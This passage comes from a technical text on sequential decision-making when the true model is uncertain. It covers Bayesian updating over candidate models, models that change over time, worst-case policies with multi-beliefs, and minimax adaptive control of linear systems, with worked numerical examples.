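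The same recipe can be applied to the two-action example. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the risky action is best above 0.6 and the safe one below, so the two candidates are the averages of those ranges, 0.8 and 0.3. The posterior now favours the wrong candidate only if the true rate is between 0.561 and 0.6, instead of between 0.5 and 0.6. The largest possible loss falls from 0.1 to 0.04 per decision. The set is universal in that it covers every policy, but it still does not contain the true rate.

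With four actions, as in the finch problem, the method can need up to 16 candidates. A 20-step grid over beliefs about 16 candidates has 3.2 billion points for each visible state, so a point-based solver is a sensible choice. The 81-state version has 4^81 (about 6 × 10^48) policies, far too many to give each its own candidate, so Pascal and colleagues confined their method to two states.

Another remedy is to check whether the leading candidate predicts well, not just better than its rivals. One way is to add a "none of these" candidate that has a small prior and spreads its predictions over all possible success rates. If its prior is 0.02 in the two-action example and 55% of risky attempts succeed, its probability is about 17% after 20 attempts and 79% after 40. It can also be used to choose an action here. After 40 attempts it estimates a success rate of 0.548, at which the safe action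 has the higher expected reward. In a larger problem, "none of these" means that any transition probability could be wrong, so the controller is back to learning everything from scratch.

An alarm that only warns the manager is simpler but slow when data are scarce. Suppose Expert 3 predicts that boxes rescue a Low population with probability 0.8 when the truth is 0.55. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs nearly 20 years in which the population is Low and boxes are used to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

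If the candidate models are deterministic, the agent can detect that its list is wrong without a separate test. The first time an outcome occurs that every remaining candidate rules out, the denominator in Bayes' rule becomes zero. Giving every outcome a small probability under each candidate prevents the division by zero, but it also removes this warning.

### A truth that changes over time

If the true candidate can change, the index m needs its own transition matrix T, where T(m'|m) is the probability that candidate m gives way to candidate m' before the next step. The update then has two parts:

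b̄(m') = Σ_m T(m'|m) b(m),

b'(m') ∝ b̄(m') P_{m'}(s'|s,a).

The first line predicts which candidate now applies, and the second corrects that prediction with the new evidence. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction by mistake, which makes the posterior wrong whenever the hidden part can change.

Suppose that in the two-action example the two models swap with probability 0.05 before each decision. An agent that was certain of model 1 now gives it only 0.95 before its next decision, so the corners of the belief simplex are no longer absorbing. Even an endless run of successes cannot raise the belief above 0.983, and two failures after such a run bring it down to 0.43. With a fixed model, an agent that started at b = 0.6 and saw ten successes in a row would need ten failures to return to 0.6. The prediction step therefore discounts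 old evidence at a rate that depends on T, which the agent has to specify. A swap probability that is too high makes the agent forget useful evidence, and one that is too low makes it slow to notice a change.

The safe action now changes the belief too. After an agent gives up on the risky action at b = 3/11, its belief drifts back towards 0.5 and reaches 0.4 after eight safe decisions, so testing the risky action again may become worthwhile.

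The model index can stay fixed even when the system changes over time. Pozzi, Memarzadeh and Klima (2017), in *Hidden-Model Processes for Adaptive Management under Uncertain Climate Change*, plan flood protection with several climate models whose transition probabilities and costs vary over the years. The correct model stays the same throughout, so the corners of the belief simplex remain absorbing, and the only extra thing the planner has to track is the date. The approach still assumes that one of the listed models is correct and that the planner can assign probabilities to all of them.

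In their setting, most of the evidence comes from climate science rather than the flood defences, so the manager's actions do not affect how fast it arrives, but the manager's assumptions about its arrival do affect the decision. In an invented example, a wall costs 10. Without it, rare large floods will cost an average of 3 a year over the next ten years if the severe model is right and nothing if the mild one is. The manager considers the two models equally likely.

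- An optimistic manager expects to know the right model in a year. Waiting costs 1.5 for the year and then 10 with probability one half, a total of 6.5, so this manager waits.
- A pessimistic manager expects never to know. The wall costs 10 and going without costs 15, so this manager builds now.

The optimistic rule is the same as QMDP. If the information never comes, a manager who follows this rule puts off the decision every year and pays 15 on average instead of 10. If it comes after a year, a manager who follows the pessimistic rule has paid 10 instead of 6.5. Pozzi and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule's regret is at most the value of early information, here 3.5, while the optimistic rule's regret has no such simple limit. Planning over the belief avoids both extremes if the manager can specify how informative future evidence will be.

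### Disputed priors and worst-case aims

A prior can also be wrong when the candidate set is right. This often matters little, because a range of priors can lead to the same plan, as it did for the salmon managers. Even a prior that changes the plan may lower expected reward only slightly. With two decisions left in the two-action example, a prior of 0.5 leads the agent to play safe, which lowers expected reward by only 0.024 if 0.6 was the better estimate. Later evidence can correct any prior that gives the true candidate some probability, as long as the agent keeps taking informative actions.

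If no prior is defensible, the agent can maximise its expected reward under the worst candidate, which may require randomising, as in Raskin and Sankur's example. Brice and colleagues show that the actions worth mixing need not be best under any candidate. In their one-decision example, the first action earns 1 under one candidate and 0 under the other, and the second does the reverse, so mixing them equally guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Mixing two other actions equally guarantees 0.75, though neither is best under either candidate. This would happen, for instance, if one earned 0.9 and 0.6 under the two candidates and the other earned 0.6 and 0.9.

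This fits the earlier result of Bovy and colleagues that the best guarantee equals the Bayes-optimal value at the least favourable prior. With those payoffs, the least favourable prior is 0.5, and a Bayesian agent that holds it expects 0.75 from either of the two further actions. But choosing just one of them guarantees only 0.6, so finding the least favourable prior gives the value but not a policy that achieves it. Bovy and colleagues also proved that the problem is equivalent whether the uncertainty is about the transition probabilities, the rewards or the starting belief.

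An agent that maximizes its worst-case expected reward can no longer work out its best action from the visible state and a single posterior. Suppose a fair coin sends the system to state A or state B, whichever candidate is true. In A the agent earns 1 under candidate 1 and 0 under candidate 2, whatever it does. In B it can choose between an action that earns 1 only under candidate 1 and an action that earns 1 only under candidate 2. The best plan takes the second action in B, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 under either candidate. If the two candidates' rewards in A were swapped, the first action would be best in B. The visible state and the posterior in B are the same in both cases, but the right choice depends on what the agent would have earned in A.

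If an agent dropped its original plan on reaching B and maximised its guarantee from there, it would mix the two actions, and the overall guarantee would fall to 0.25. A Bayes-optimal agent's later preferences never conflict with its original plan in this way.

Brice and colleagues replace the posterior with a multi-belief, which has one entry per candidate and assigns no probabilities to the candidates. Each entry is either a belief about the hidden state under that candidate or a mark showing that the evidence has ruled the candidate out. When the state is visible, as in the finch problem, a multi-belief is the visible state and the list of surviving candidates. For each multi-belief, the planner calculates which lists of M expected payoffs, one per candidate, are achievable. It keeps whole lists because a weighted average would need a prior. While acting, the agent must also remember which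 list it is aiming for. Even so, Brice and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of decisions the problem is in the same complexity class as an ordinary POMDP.

### A worst-case controller for linear systems

Control engineers have a worst-case method that also tolerates some error in the candidates. Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, considers systems of the form

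x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,

where x is the visible state, u is the control input and w is a disturbance. The matrices A and B are one of M known pairs. An imaginary opponent chooses the pair and the disturbances so as to maximise the size of the states and inputs, minus a penalty of g² times the size of the disturbances. If the controller can keep this total bounded, g limits how much the system amplifies disturbances.

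The controller needs only the current state and a matrix that sums the products of past states, inputs and next states. From this matrix it can calculate the total squared disturbance each candidate would need to explain the data. The proposed rule picks the candidate with the smallest total and uses the feedback designed for it. If the disturbances were Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction and the priors were equal, this candidate would be the most likely model. Here the rule comes with a guarantee, provided that a set of matrix inequalities has a solution. If there is no solution, the designer tries a larger g. The method may miss the smallest possible g, although *Minimax Adaptive Control for State Matrix with Unknown Sign* (Rantzer, 2019) gives the exact optimum for two candidates that differ only in the sign of A.

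In Rantzer's main example, the controller influences an object's position through its acceleration, without knowing whether a positive input pushes the object forwards or backwards. No fixed linear feedback can stabilise both cases. The adaptive rule stabilises both, with g = 19. It uses larger inputs at first, which reveal the sign, and then behaves like a standard controller for the right candidate. The worst disturbance grows exponentially, because the controller becomes confident about the sign unless the disturbance keeps the state large compared with past data.

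The guarantee covers any disturbance, including one caused by model errors. By the small-gain theorem, the system remains stable if the unmodelled effects are less than about 1/19 as large as the weighted states and inputs. This gives limited protection when the true system is outside the candidate set, which Bayes' rule does not provide. The controller still assumes that the true candidate never changes. In a simulation where the sign changed at step 10, the controller took longer to learn the new sign than it had taken to learn the first, because the earlier data still supported the old sign.

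### Choosing between the two aims

A worst-case policy suits a decision-maker who must justify the result under each candidate separately, such as someone choosing a treatment for two patient populations. It also suits systems where a single failure is unacceptable. In other cases it can give up substantial average reward. With two decisions left in the two-action example, the worst-case agent takes the safe action twice and earns 1.2. If there is good evidence that model 1 has probability 0.95, taking the risky action twice earns 1.54 on average.

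The worst-case objective needs no prior, but it depends heavily on which models are on the list. Suppose the agent has one decision left, and someone adds a far-fetched third model in which the safe action pays 0.1 and the risky one pays 0.5 on average. The worst-case agent, which previously played safe, now takes the risky action with probability 0.625, and its guaranteed average payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.35. A Bayesian agent that gives the new model a probability of 0.001 acts almost exactly as before. But the designer must justify that probability, and a small prior does not reduce the loss if the far-fetched model is true.

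When the advisers' priors differ only within a limited range, the agent can compare plans across that range. Suppose the probability of model 1 is between 0.55 and 0.8, with two decisions left. Playing safe twice guarantees 1.2 but falls short of the best plan by 0.192 at the upper end of the range. Taking the risky action first and then responding to the outcome is never more than 0.018 worse than the best plan in this range.
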